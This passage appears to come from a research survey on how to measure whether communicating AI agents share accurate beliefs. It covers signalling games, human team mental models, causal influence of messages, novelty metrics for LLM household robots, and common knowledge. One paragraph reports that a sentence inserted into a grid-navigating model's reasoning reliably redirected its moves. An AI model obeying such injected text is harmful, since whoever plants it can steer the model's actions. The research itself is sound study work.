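Some of the earliest evidence that artificial agents can agree without being accurate comes from signalling games, in which small neural networks develop a code from scratch. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) studies a version in which a sender and a receiver get the same two photographs of different kinds of object. Only the sender knows which photograph is the target. It sends one of 100 initially meaningless symbols, and the receiver picks a photograph. Both networks get a point if the receiver is right, and training adjusts them to earn more points.

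Each network converts a photograph into a list of numbers, called its representation. One can't compare the sender's numbers with the receiver's directly, because the tenth number may stand for something different in each. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) gets around this by comparing how the two networks arrange the same items:

1. Give both networks the same set of items and record their representations.
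2. Within each network, calculate how similar every pair of items is. Bouchacourt and Baroni used the cosine of the angle between the two representations.
3. Rank the pairs from least to most similar, separately for each network.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two rankings. This is the RSA score, which runs from −1 to 1.

For example, take three pictures of a cup, a plate and a lamp, and compare the two networks with the pictures themselves:

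| Pair | Similarity in the sender | Similarity in the receiver | Similarity of the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup and plate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| plate and lamp | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| cup and lamp | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The sender and receiver rank the pairs in the same order, so their RSA score is 1, even though the numbers differ. The pictures have the opposite order, so each network's score with the pictures is −1.

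Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of networks, and 96 learned to communicate. In the successful pairs, sender and receiver had an average RSA score of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input images. In the four unsuccessful pairs, sender and receiver scored 0.39 with each other, but their scores with the images were higher, at 0.58 for senders and 0.42 for receivers. The

successful networks' representations seem to have become alike partly by moving away from the images. In one successful pair, the sender's representations of a cabin in a field and a telephone were almost identical (0.94), while those of two avocados were quite different (−0.27).

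Pictures of the same kind of object became less alike in the sender's representations. They would have become more alike if the networks had lost detail because they stopped telling one dog from another, which the game never required. Pairs of networks trained on photographs could also communicate about pure visual noise, choosing the right one of two noise patterns 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The networks had apparently learned to compare low-level features of the input rather than to name objects.

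In a harder version, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which should have encouraged a code for "dog" or "chair". Only 19 of 100 pairs succeeded. In those pairs, the sender and receiver scored 0.90 with each other and about 0.4 with the images, so the drift was smaller than in the easier version but still large.

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same pattern with a newer vision system and longer messages. As training went on, the networks' representations became more like each other and less like the images. The researchers then added a training penalty that grew as the networks' RSA scores fell, both with each other and with the images. The penalty stopped the drift, but success in the game stayed about the same. The networks also did not do better on a stricter test,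 in which they had to distinguish scenes such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. The game's score, like the household success rate, depended little on whether the agents represented their surroundings accurately.

These results apply only partly to language-model agents. "Input" here means the output of an existing vision network, so the low scores show that the agents departed from that network's way of sorting images, but don't directly show that they departed from reality. The drift also came from training two networks together on a private code. Household robots that run on ready-made language models start with ordinary human words, and their networks don't change while they talk.

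RSA would work on such agents, but two copies of one model can get a high score without communicating, because identical networks represent the same input in the same way. If a researcher gave both copies only the words "kettle", "teapot" and "lamp", the RSA score would be 1 whatever house the robots were in. Even Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks had scores above zero before training, because they had similar designs and started from random values chosen in the same way.

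Putting the words into each robot's own prompt would make the representations differ somewhat, but a high score could still mean only that the model represents kettles and teapots similarly. To learn about the robots' beliefs, the researcher would need representations that depend on this particular house, such as representations of where each object is, and a baseline score from robots that don't communicate.

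### Shared mental models in human teams

Psychologists have measured agreement and accuracy separately in human teams, calling them the similarity and accuracy of team mental models. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, studied 71 combat teams of seven or eight soldiers in the Singapore army. They gave each soldier 14 statements about tasks, equipment and procedures, such as "Team members are cross-trained to carry out other members' tasks". Each soldier rated how closely related the statements in each of the 91 possible pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 7. A second set of 14 statements covered aspects of teamwork such as trust and open communication.

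A program called Pathfinder turned each soldier's ratings into a network with links between closely related statements. Lim and Klein calculated the similarity of two soldiers' networks with the same kind of ratio as observation convergence, applied to links instead of objects. They then averaged the similarity over all the pairs in a team. To measure accuracy, they compared each soldier's network with the average network of three experienced captains.

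Three weeks later, assessors rated how well and how efficiently each team carried out six exercises, such as laying an ambush or evacuating the injured.

| Measure | Correlation with the team's performance |
|---|---|
| Accuracy about tasks and equipment | 0.42 |
| Similarity about tasks and equipment | 0.29 |
| Accuracy about teamwork | 0.23 |
| Similarity about teamwork | 0.21 |

Accuracy about tasks was the best predictor when each measure was considered alone. But when Lim and Klein put accuracy and similarity about tasks into one regression, which also adjusted for differences between the three battalions, similarity had the larger standardized coefficient (0.32, compared with 0.19 for accuracy). The two measures were strongly correlated (0.57), partly because soldiers who all think like the experts must also think like each other. The study's 71 teams are too few to establish which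 matters more.

"Accuracy" in this research also means agreement with experts, who may be wrong or disagree with one another. For example, the three captains' networks had an average similarity of 0.71 for tasks and only 0.59 for teamwork.

The evidence on similarity is much broader. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, combined results from 1,363 teams and found an average correlation between similarity and performance of 0.29, or 0.33 after correcting for imprecise measurement. The corrected figure corresponds to about 11% of the variation in performance. The correlation depended on how researchers measured people's mental models. It was 0.23 when people rated how related pairs of concepts were, as Lim and Klein's soldiers did, and 0.56 when researchers analysed people's own accounts or diagrams, though the second figure comes from only 47 teams.

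*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021), a larger analysis of 107 studies, gives an average of 0.35 and a range of 0.22 to 0.42 for different kinds of team. Besides similarity, it covers transactive memory, in which members specialize and know whom to ask for what. Niler and colleagues cite earlier work in which transactive memory predicted performance better than shared mental models did. In human teams, then, knowing who knows what also helps, and may help more than knowing the same things.

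Neither of these averages isolates accuracy. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus left out studies that compared team members only with an expert. Individual studies of accuracy have had mixed results. Of the three earlier studies that Lim and Klein review, one found that accuracy predicted performance and two did not.

The evidence is also mixed on whether a shared model helps more when it is correct. One of those three studies found that teams did best when they shared a high-quality model of teamwork, while Lim and Klein found no such combined effect. In *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, Resick, Murase and colleagues had 56 teams run a simulated city before and after an earthquake. The quality of members' models was most strongly related to team adaptation when the models differed, and unrelated to it when they were similar.

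The choice of measure may explain part of the confusion. Resick and colleagues measured the same teams' models with networks, priority rankings and importance ratings, and the results from the three methods hardly matched. Only the networks predicted how well teams adapted and performed. All these figures are also correlations, so better training or more able members could produce both similar models and good performance. Similarity appears to have a moderate and well-replicated link with performance in human teams, but the separate contribution of accuracy is still uncertain.

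### Four ways for mental models to go wrong

A single similarity score doesn't show what kind of mismatch a team has. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *Are you with me?*, divide mismatches into four types, which one can illustrate with the kettle:

- In a *belief contradiction*, A believes the kettle is in the kitchen and B believes it isn't.
- In an *omission*, B knows about the kettle and A has no belief about it.
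- A *false belief* conflicts with the established facts, such as A's belief that the kettle is in the kitchen when it is in the bedroom.
- An *unsupported belief* is one that neither the known facts nor the partner's beliefs confirm or contradict.

Contradictions and omissions are failures of agreement, and false beliefs are failures of accuracy. If both robots believe the kettle is in the same wrong room, their beliefs are false but do not contradict each other.

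Kowalyshyn and Scheutz applied this scheme to 20 pairs of people playing a video game. One player had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, and the other had strong binoculars but no descriptions. A language model went through their transcripts, updated each player's presumed beliefs and looked for mismatches. It found 1,447 mismatches over four eight-minute levels, between 44 and 176 per pair. Most were omissions. False and unsupported beliefs were rare, usually no more than two per level when they occurred.

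There were many omissions partly because the game gave one player information that the other lacked. The method also infers omissions from what a player's role implies they should know, without asking the player. Omissions need not do harm. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz accept that they may be tolerable if people can share knowledge when they need it, and robots that have split the rooms between them would have many omissions and still tidy the house.

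A pair's average number of mismatches in the first three levels correlated at 0.56 with its number in the fourth. The researchers warn this may only mean that some pairs consistently have more mismatches than others. Their evidence that mismatches harm performance is slight because it comes from just two pairs. One scored 8 points out of 19 for identifying targets, and the other, which had more mismatches, scored 5.

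The distinction between the types still helps in interpreting cases like Episode 315. At step 2, the robots contradicted each other, and one correctly said that it had not moved the kettle. By step 5, they had agreed on the false belief, which a researcher who counted only contradictions would have recorded as an improvement.

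## What messages carry and how listeners use them

In Episode 315, one robot gave up a true belief about the kettle after its partner told it the belief was wrong. Comparing the robots' beliefs before and after shows that a belief changed, but not whether the dialogue changed it. To find that out, a researcher has to study what determines the sender's messages and how those messages affect the receiver.

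### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, gave these two relationships names. Their agents were small neural networks that had to develop a code through training, but the definitions apply to any agents. Let **m**, **o** and **a** be the messages an agent sends, the observations it makes and the actions it takes during a run. The agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages are statistically dependent on its observations or its actions:

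*P*(**m**, **o**) ≠ *P*(**m**) *P*(**o**)  or  *P*(**m**, **a**) ≠ *P*(**m**) *P*(**a**)

Robot B meets this condition if it sends "bedroom" more often when it has seen the kettle there.

An agent shows *positive listening* if some message from its partner would make it behave differently than an empty message would:

‖π(*o*, *m*) − π(*o*, **0**)‖ > 0 for some message *m*

Here π is the agent's policy, *o* is what it observes, **0** is the empty message, and the bars denote the distance between the courses of action expected after the message and after the empty message. Robot A is listening if it would search the kitchen after silence but the bedroom after B's message.

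These are weak conditions, as Lowe and colleagues acknowledge. If A starts searching the house whenever any message arrives, it passes the test for listening without using the message's content. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, offer a stricter version called sensitivity, which is the number of alternative messages that would have led to a different action. Suppose B can name any of four rooms or stay silent. When B names a room, A's sensitivity is 1 if it reacts to every room name alike and 4 if it drives to whichever room B names.

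### Measuring influence by changing the message

A correlation between A's actions and B's messages doesn't show that A is listening, since both robots may be reacting to the same thing. A's actions can also look unrelated to B's messages even though A uses every one of them. Suppose B always announces its next move truthfully and A always picks the best reply, but the best reply to a given move depends on the situation and is "left" half the time and "right" half the time. Averaged over many situations, the correlation disappears.

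Lowe and colleagues avoid both errors with a measure called the *causal influence of communication* (CIC). The one-step version works like this:

1. Put both agents in a situation and record the probability *p*(*m*) that the sender would send each possible message.
2. Give the receiver each message in turn, keeping everything else the same, and record the probability *p*(*a* | *m*) of each action.
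3. Calculate how much the message and the action depend on each other in that situation.
4. Average the result over many situations.

The calculation in the third step is

CIC = Σₘ Σₐ *p*(*m*) *p*(*a* | *m*) ln [*p*(*a* | *m*) / *p*(*a*)]

where *p*(*a*) is the probability of the action averaged over the messages. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose B is equally likely to send "bedroom" or "kitchen", and A goes to the room B names 90% of the time. Then *p*(*a*) is 0.5 for each room, and CIC is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats. It would be 0 if A's choice didn't depend on the message, and ln 2, or 0.69, if A always obeyed.

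Language models can write an unlimited number of messages, so step 2 can't cover all of them. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling messages the sender might have sent and following the receiver's behaviour for longer than one step. The formula also misses the receiver's reliance on a message if the sender would always write that message in a given situation, because *p*(*m*) is then 1 and CIC is 0. Giving a set of candidate messages equal weight avoids this.

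Switching the channel off to see whether the team does worse can mislead, because a trained network may fail when part of its usual input disappears, even if that part was useless. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, add that the channel can help agents during training merely by giving their networks extra capacity. This second problem doesn't affect ready-made language models that do no further training. They also describe agents that passed information through the number of turns they took, whatever the messages contained, so an experimenter who changed only the words would have missed it.

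### Messages that carried information nobody used

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on simple games in which each agent picks an action and a table gives the payoffs. Each agent had two, four or eight possible actions, and before acting, the agents could exchange symbols from a set of four, six or ten. When the table stayed the same, the agents didn't learn to signal. When the researchers drew a new table for every round, each agent's messages began to predict its next action. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its action (0 means no relationship).

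Next, the researchers replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the other agent, so the messages couldn't help. The agents kept signalling just as much.

| Speaker consistency | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receiver gets random symbols | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
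| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The last two rows show why. Each agent used the same inner layers to choose its message and its action. During training, those layers came to separate situations by the action each one called for, and the messages reflected that separation as a by-product. With separate networks for messages and actions, the relationship between the two almost vanished.

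Measurements of the causal influence of communication (CIC) confirmed that the agents weren't listening. The printed values need correcting, because their minimum is the logarithm of the number of messages, while the formula's minimum is 0. Subtracting that logarithm leaves average influences of 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 nats for the three sizes of game. The agents had little reason to listen, since both could see both payoff tables, and an agent's message barely helped a separate network predict that agent's action.

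Lowe and colleagues expect that an agent's messages can match its actions even when its partner doesn't use them, wherever messages and actions share inner layers, though this may not happen often. Language-model agents share layers in this way. In Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's free-message condition, the model writes the message and the action in a single response, so the two should match whether or not the partner uses the message.

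Some evidence suggests that current language models also leave useful messages unused. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had language models classify the errors in 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. Failures of recovery or correction appeared in 94.9% of them, including cases where agents received a correction or new evidence and kept their answer. Among 500 debates that ended correctly, the figure was 37%, while reasoning errors were equally common in both groups (35%). Part of the difference in recovery follows from how the groups were defined, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has failed to recover from its mistakes. The labelling model also had the outcome of the failed debates but not of the others.

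### An order is not a report

Suppose B sends A the message "clean the cup". A already knows where the cup is and was about to pick up the lamp, but now it cleans the cup. The message changed A's behaviour, so A is listening and CIC would be high, but A may have learned nothing about the house. If B had instead told A that the vase was in the study, A would have learned something but might still have picked up the lamp as planned.

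Listening in this formal sense therefore doesn't show that two agents share beliefs. Lowe and colleagues informally describe listening as an agent updating its belief or altering its behaviour, but their formula covers only behaviour. They also note that an agent may send a message to share an observation, to reveal what it has done or to get its partner to act, and they call for new metrics to evaluate these possibilities.

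Orders and reports overlap. "Clean the cup" implies that there is a cup and that it's dirty, so a robot that had never come across the cup would learn of it from the order. "Take the east rooms" implies much less. The distinction depends on which beliefs about the house a message changes, and the message's grammar is only a rough guide to that.

Okcu and colleagues found that words naming an action can easily redirect a language model. At various points in the reasoning of a model navigating a grid, they inserted a sentence asserting that its second most probable move was the correct one, without adding any new fact about the grid. The model always switched to that move when it had given its most probable move a probability below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. The inserted sentence appeared as part of the model's own reasoning, so a message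 from a partner might have less effect.

### Changing a message and checking both effects

An experimenter can test whether a receiver learns from a message or only obeys it by altering the message and then examining the receiver's beliefs as well as its actions. Suppose A needs the kettle, and B is about to report that it is in the east bedroom. The experimenter stops the run just before the message arrives and makes five copies of A. The first copy gets the real message, and the second gets the same sentence with "hall" in place of "east bedroom". The third gets only an order to go to the east bedroom, the fourth gets an irrelevant remark of the same length as the real message, and the fifth gets nothing.

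The experimenter then duplicates each copy. One duplicate answers a private probe about where the kettle is, and the other simply carries on, so that the question can't influence the route. Because language models vary from run to run, each version needs many repetitions. Comparing any two versions gives one of four results:

| A's answer about the kettle | A's route | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
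| changes | changes | A took in the report and used it |
| changes | stays the same | A took in the report but didn't use it, or doesn't need it yet |
| stays the same | changes | A followed the message as an order |
| stays the same | stays the same | A ignored the message |

Only the top two rows are evidence that the message changed A's picture of the house, and even they don't show that the picture is right. A robot that believes every message will look like an excellent listener, and the false "correction" in Episode 315 would count as a highly effective message. The experimenter should therefore include cases where A has already seen the kettle and ought to reject the altered message.

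Published work supplies parts of such a test. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) keeps the receiver's earlier reasoning and answer fixed while changing what it hears from outside, and tells the receiver to change its answer only if it finds a concrete error or better evidence. The tasks include multiple-choice and numerical problems, where giving an answer is the only action, so the receiver can't believe one thing and act on another, as it can in a house. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) focuses on belief. Its benchmark, BeliefTrack, uses small closed worlds in which some information should change the model's beliefs, some should leave them unchanged, and some is irrelevant.

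### Information novelty

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür examine messages from the sender's side, asking whether robots tell each other things the partner hasn't seen. Let *V*ₛ and *V*ᵣ be the observation sets of the sender and receiver, and μ(*m*) the set of things named in message *m*. Information novelty is the share of those things that only the sender has seen:

IN(*m*) = |μ(*m*) ∩ (*V*ₛ \ *V*ᵣ)| / |μ(*m*)|

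In the tidy house, A has seen the cup, plate, lamp and book, and B has seen the book, kettle, toy and vase. A sends a message that names the cup, the book and the nonexistent clock. The cup is the only one of the three that A has seen and B hasn't, so IN is 1/3. In Episode 771, the four-legged robot's first status report named four things, two of which only the robot had seen, so IN was 0.50.

The formula compares the message only with what the receiver has seen and ignores what it has heard. If A reports the cup's position five times and B never sees the cup, the formula counts the cup as new all five times. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür write that the measure captures new observations "rather than repeating what the receiver has already heard", but the formula can't distinguish new observations from repeated ones. Comparing the message with the receiver's belief set instead would fix this.

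### Belief-sensitive messaging

A high novelty score may only mean that the robots have seen different things, so that almost anything they mention is new to the partner. Belief-sensitive messaging (BSM) corrects for this by subtracting a base rate:

BSM = *P*(*v* ∈ *V*ₛ \ *V*ᵣ | *v* ∈ μ(*m*)) − *P*(*v* ∈ *V*ₛ \ *V*ᵣ | *v* ∈ *V*ₛ)

The first term is the chance that an object the sender mentions is new to the receiver, and the second is the same chance for an object the sender has seen. For A's message, the first term is 1/3. Three of the four objects A has seen are new to B, so the second term is 3/4 and BSM is 1/3 − 3/4 ≈ −0.42. If A had named only the cup, plate and lamp, BSM would have been 1 − 3/4 = +0.25.

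A positive score means the sender favours things its partner hasn't seen. Zero means it mentions them no more often than it would by picking at random from what it knows. A robot that reports everything it has seen also scores zero, because it mentions new things at exactly the base rate. This is awkward, since forcing agents to disclose everything is what rescued the teams in HiddenBench.

The prompt asked the robots to put a label on each message, such as PLAN or STATUS, which allowed the researchers to break down the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

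| Type of message | Costed messages (SC) | Free messages (ACF) |
|---|---|---|
| PLAN | −0.155 | lower than −0.155 |
| STATUS | +0.001 | −0.194 |
| BLOCKED | −0.065 | −0.156 |
| CONFIRM | −0.009 | −0.252 |
| CORRECT | 0.000 | −0.118 |
| All messages | −0.085 | −0.232 |

Plans lowered the overall score in SC, which is unsurprising because two robots planning a job naturally talk about things they both know. The paper describes a negative score as a sign of coordination rather than of a failure to consider the partner. The poster is more critical of the free-message robots, which it describes as talking "to no audience model in particular". BSM can't establish that, because a robot could know exactly what its partner has seen and still mostly send orders about shared objects.

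Every type of message scored lower when messages became free. Confirmations fell from −0.009 to −0.252, and status messages from about zero to −0.194. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the lower score for status messages to robots that kept sending nearly identical updates. Repetition alone wouldn't lower the score, because something the receiver hasn't seen counts as new each time. Repetition would lower it if the robots mostly repeated updates about things both had seen, or if the receiver came across what the sender was reporting before the next update.

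### Do ungrounded mentions explain the negative scores?

About two thirds of the mentions were ungrounded. A thing that neither robot has seen cannot be in *V*ₛ \ *V*ᵣ, so every ungrounded mention lowers the first term of the formula as printed. In SC, 59 of 511 mentions were of something only the sender had seen. If we count only mentions of things the sender had seen, the share is 59 of 169, three times as high.

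The paper doesn't give the base rates, but they follow from the BSM scores if the researchers pooled all the mentions in a condition:

| | SC | ACF |
|---|---|---|
| BSM | −0.085 | −0.232 |
| New to receiver, out of all mentions | 59/511 = 0.115 | 31/375 = 0.083 |
| Base rate this implies | 0.200 | 0.315 |
| New to receiver, out of mentions of things the sender had seen | 59/169 = 0.349 | 31/126 = 0.246 |
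| Base rate this implies | 0.434 | 0.478 |

If the researchers used all mentions, as the formula requires, the base rate in SC was 0.200. When the robots mentioned things they had seen, they picked new ones at a rate of 0.349, well above the base rate, so ungrounded mentions would account for the whole negative score. In ACF, ungrounded mentions would account for most of the negative score, leaving 0.246 − 0.315 = −0.07.

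An appendix suggests that the researchers did not calculate BSM with the printed formula. When GPT-4.1-mini reread 60 messages, it found four times as many ungrounded mentions as the program had. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that BSM is unaffected, because the ratio of sender-only mentions to shared ones stayed about the same. This follows only if the calculation leaves out ungrounded mentions. With the printed formula, the first term would have dropped from 10/63 (0.159) to 17/206 (0.083), a fall nearly as large as the entire SC score. If the researchers did leave these mentions out, hallucination does not affect BSM, and the robots did favour things both had seen.

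We can't tell which is right because the two terms of BSM aren't reported separately. The answer also affects how to explain why BSM is 0.147 lower in ACF than in SC. If the calculation covers only things the sender had seen, about 0.10 of the difference comes from what the robots chose to mention. If it covers all mentions, only 0.03 does, and the rest comes from a higher base rate, meaning the robots had more unshared knowledge to begin with. In either case, the program missed most of what the free-message robots referred to.

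### Sufficiency, selection and utilisation

Novelty and BSM measure only the sender's side of communication. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, by Chu and Shen, follows information through to a decision, using tasks simple enough to calculate the right answer at every stage. In their terms, successful communication requires *sufficiency* of the message's form, *selection* of facts by the sender and *utilisation* by the receiver. They tested three fairly small open models: the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, and Gemma-4-E4B.

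**Sufficiency.** In the example of the delivered and required connectors, agents that exchange only their probabilities of a match still give a match a probability of 50%. Chu and Shen score predictions by log loss, which is the logarithmic score with natural logarithms and the sign reversed, so the loss here is −ln 0.5 = ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Agents that exchange the connector types can be certain whether they match, so their loss is 0. Exchanging only probabilities therefore raises their loss by ln 2 nats, even though both reports are perfectly accurate.

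In general, let *Y* be the outcome, *U* all the agents' private evidence, *S* what they share, and *P*\* the exact probabilities they should report. If *R*\*(*Z*) is the lowest expected loss achievable from *S* together with information *Z*, the reporting loss is

Δ = *R*\*(*P*\*) − *R*\*(*U*) = *I*(*Y*; *U* | *S*, *P*\*)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the outcome and the private evidence, given the shared information and the reports. It is zero if the reports contain everything in the private evidence that is relevant to the outcome.

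Probabilities are sufficient when the agents' private observations are independent of each other, given the outcome and the shared evidence. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, three agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all see the same inspection of a machine. Suppose the inspection is 75% reliable and indicates a fault, giving odds of 3 to 1. Two sensors also indicate a fault and one doesn't. The agents' own odds are 7, 7 and 9/7. Multiplying these gives 63, which is far too high because it counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives the correct odds of 7, or a probability of 87.5%. In logarithms, with *n* agents, the rule is

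logit *P*(*Y* | *S*, *U*) = Σ logit *P*ᵢ − (*n* − 1) logit *P*(*Y* | *S*)

With this rule, both Qwen models matched the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. But when the agents had to compare a product's connector, capacity and temperature rating with an order, every model got only 44 of 60 answers right using the same rule. Passing on the specifications themselves gave 60 out of 60.

Chu and Shen also built nine versions of a sensor task with different reporting losses. For the larger Qwen model, the extra loss from exchanging probabilities instead of facts was within 0.020 nats of Δ in every version. For the smaller Qwen model, exchanging probabilities seemed better than exchanging facts in six of the nine versions. Comparison with the exact answers shows that this happened because the smaller model gave invalid predictions in 19 of 288 cases when it had all the facts, and each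 one was heavily penalized.

**Selection.** In the lookup task, one agent has a manual that gives a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and the other knows which code has come up. If the code's holder speaks first, identifying one of 64 codes takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1. If the manual's holder has to speak without knowing the code, it needs a number of bits proportional to the size of the manual to be reliable. To measure the benefit of asking first, Chu and Shen compare the losses *L* when only one agent knows the code and when everyone does:

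*D* = (*L*one-shot − *L*ask first)private − (*L*one-shot − *L*ask first)public

When messages were limited to 64 tokens (the word pieces that language models process), *D* was 0.484 nats for the larger Qwen. The advantage disappeared when a program compressed the manual into a code that fit within the limit.

| Correct answers | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product check, probabilities | 44/60 | 44/60 | 44/60 |
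| Product check, a fixed rule sends the facts | 60/60 | 60/60 | 60/60 |
| Product check, discussion | 50/60 | 53/60 | 49/60 |
| Lookup, a fixed rule sends part of the manual | 74/100 | 74/100 | 37/50 |
| Lookup, agents ask first | 100/100 | 100/100 | 35/50 |

Discussion did worse than the fixed rule in the product check because the agents left facts out. In all 17 of the Qwen models' errors, the discussion was missing a fact from the set Chu and Shen had identified as sufficient, and the same models answered correctly when given all the facts. The omissions were partly due to the set-up, in which the first speaker was advised to send at most two facts when three were relevant.

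**Utilisation.** With a manual of 1,024 entries in compact code, the larger Qwen answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. It had received the complete table and the error code, so missing information can't explain the three errors. When Chu and Shen repeated the test with identical prompts and eight times as much room for reasoning, the model got all 25 right.

These comparisons can separate failures that produce almost the same score:

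| Case | Correct | Where it went wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product check with probabilities, Qwen 27B | 73% | format | The agents' probabilities were exact, and the facts gave 60/60. |
| Lookup with part of the manual, Qwen 27B | 74% | selection by the manual's holder | The right entry was in the message in 29 of 100 cases. |
| Lookup with asking first, Gemma | 70% | selection by the code's holder | The code was missing in 32 of 50 exchanges. All 16 cases where code and entry both arrived were correct. |

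A better model couldn't have helped in the first case, because even a perfect reasoner would have lacked the necessary information. But a researcher who saw only scores of 70% to 74% might have tried one in all three cases.

Applying this method to household robots would be harder. Chu and Shen knew the probability of every case because they had generated the cases themselves, and nobody has such figures for a furnished house. In the experiments where agents exchanged facts, software copied the facts into the messages, so no agent could report a clock that didn't exist. The receiver also output only a probability about the world, so a message could not order it to act. A robot that drives to the east bedroom may have learned where the kettle is or may just be following an order, so researchers would still need to ask it privately where the kettle is.

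## What agents know about each other's knowledge

Suppose both robots know that the cup is on the kitchen floor. Both follow the rule that the nearer robot fetches an object if it knows where the object is, and otherwise the other robot goes. B is nearer, so it sets off. A doesn't know that B has been in the kitchen, so it sets off too, and they meet at the cup. Both have the same correct belief about the cup, but A makes a wasted trip because it doesn't know that B knows where the cup is.

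Something like this may have happened to Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's silent robots, which kept choosing the same action even though their records of the house largely matched.

### Three ways for a group to know something

Computer scientists encountered this problem in networks of machines that have to act together. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe several states of knowledge a group can be in, three of which are relevant here. The notation *K*_A φ means "A knows that φ".

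- **Distributed knowledge.** The group has distributed knowledge of φ if φ follows from what its members know between them. Suppose both robots know there is a kettle somewhere. A has searched every room except the hall and the east bedroom, and B has searched the hall. Neither knows where the kettle is, but together their findings place it in the east bedroom.
- **Everyone knows.** *E*φ means that *K*_A φ and *K*_B φ are both true. If each robot has driven through the kitchen alone and seen the cup, both know where it is.
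- **Common knowledge.** *C*φ means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end: *E*φ, *EE*φ, *EEE*φ and so forth. If the robots face each other in the kitchen with the cup between them, and each can see that the other sees it, the cup's position is common knowledge.

The robots that collided had *E*φ but not *EE*φ.

Observation convergence covers only the first two states. It divides what both robots have seen by what at least one has seen. The denominator is roughly their distributed knowledge, excluding anything they could work out by combining facts. The ratio doesn't measure common knowledge, so two robots can score 1 even if they know nothing about each other.

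In these definitions, an agent can know only what is true. Replacing "knows" with "believes" gives states of the same kind in which the whole group can be wrong, as with the nonexistent clock.

### The coordinated attack

Common knowledge turns out to be very hard to create by sending messages. The classic argument concerns two generals camped on either side of an enemy. If they attack together they win, and if one attacks alone it is a disaster. They can communicate only by messenger. The argument has three premises:

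1. Neither general ever attacks unless the other attacks at the same time.
2. They have no plan in advance, so if no message arrives, neither attacks.
3. The enemy may capture any messenger, and a general learns that a message arrived only if a later message confirms it.

Suppose that some exchange of messages leads to an attack, and take the one in which the fewest messages arrive. By premise 2, at least one must arrive. The general who sent the last one gets no confirmation and so cannot tell whether it arrived. That general would therefore attack even if the enemy had captured the last messenger, and by premise 1 the other general would have to attack too. But then an exchange in which one fewer message arrives would also lead to an attack, which contradicts the choice of the exchange with the fewest. So no exchange leads to an attack, however many confirmations the generals send.

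Halpern and Moses explain the result through common knowledge. A group needs it to act simultaneously but can't attain it when communication isn't guaranteed. They also show that, strictly speaking, practical systems can't attain common knowledge. Since machines do coordinate in practice, Halpern and Moses introduce weaker variants that many systems can attain.

The usual reply to the argument is that most teams don't need what premise 1 requires. If both robots drive to the cup, they waste a trip. Suppose B announces that it will fetch the cup, and one message in ten gets lost. Both robots then drive to the cup one time in ten. If B sends the message three times and losses are independent, this happens one time in a thousand. B will never be certain that A got the message, but the robots don't need that certainty to avoid most wasted trips.

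Premise 3 often fails too. In Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's set-up, every message arrives, but the receiver's model may not use it. To check whether its message was understood, a robot still has to look for evidence in what its partner writes or does.

### Common ground in conversation

Philosophers and psychologists have studied the same problem in people, who seem to manage without working through an endless series of "she knows that I know". In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explains common knowledge in terms of a public situation that meets three conditions: everyone has reason to believe that the situation holds, it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and it indicates to everyone the fact that is common knowledge. The two robots with the cup between them are in such a situation. Lewis's account requires only that people have reasons to believe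 these things, so nobody has to form infinitely many beliefs.

In the 2002 paper "Common Ground", Robert Stalnaker, another philosopher, defines a statement as common ground if everyone in a conversation accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. Because people can accept something just to get on with a conversation, common ground in this sense can be false, and some who accept it may privately doubt it.

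The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan (1991) describe a process they call grounding, which *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarizes as presentation and acceptance. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as an acknowledgement or a relevant next turn. They move on once the understanding is good enough for their current purpose, and they try to keep their combined effort low. In effect, people deal with the coordinated attack problem in practice by stopping when another confirmation isn't worth the effort.

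An evaluator following Stalnaker's account could find out what each agent accepts and what it thinks the others accept, while one following Clark and Brennan's could look for signs of acceptance in the dialogue.

### Asking one robot about the other

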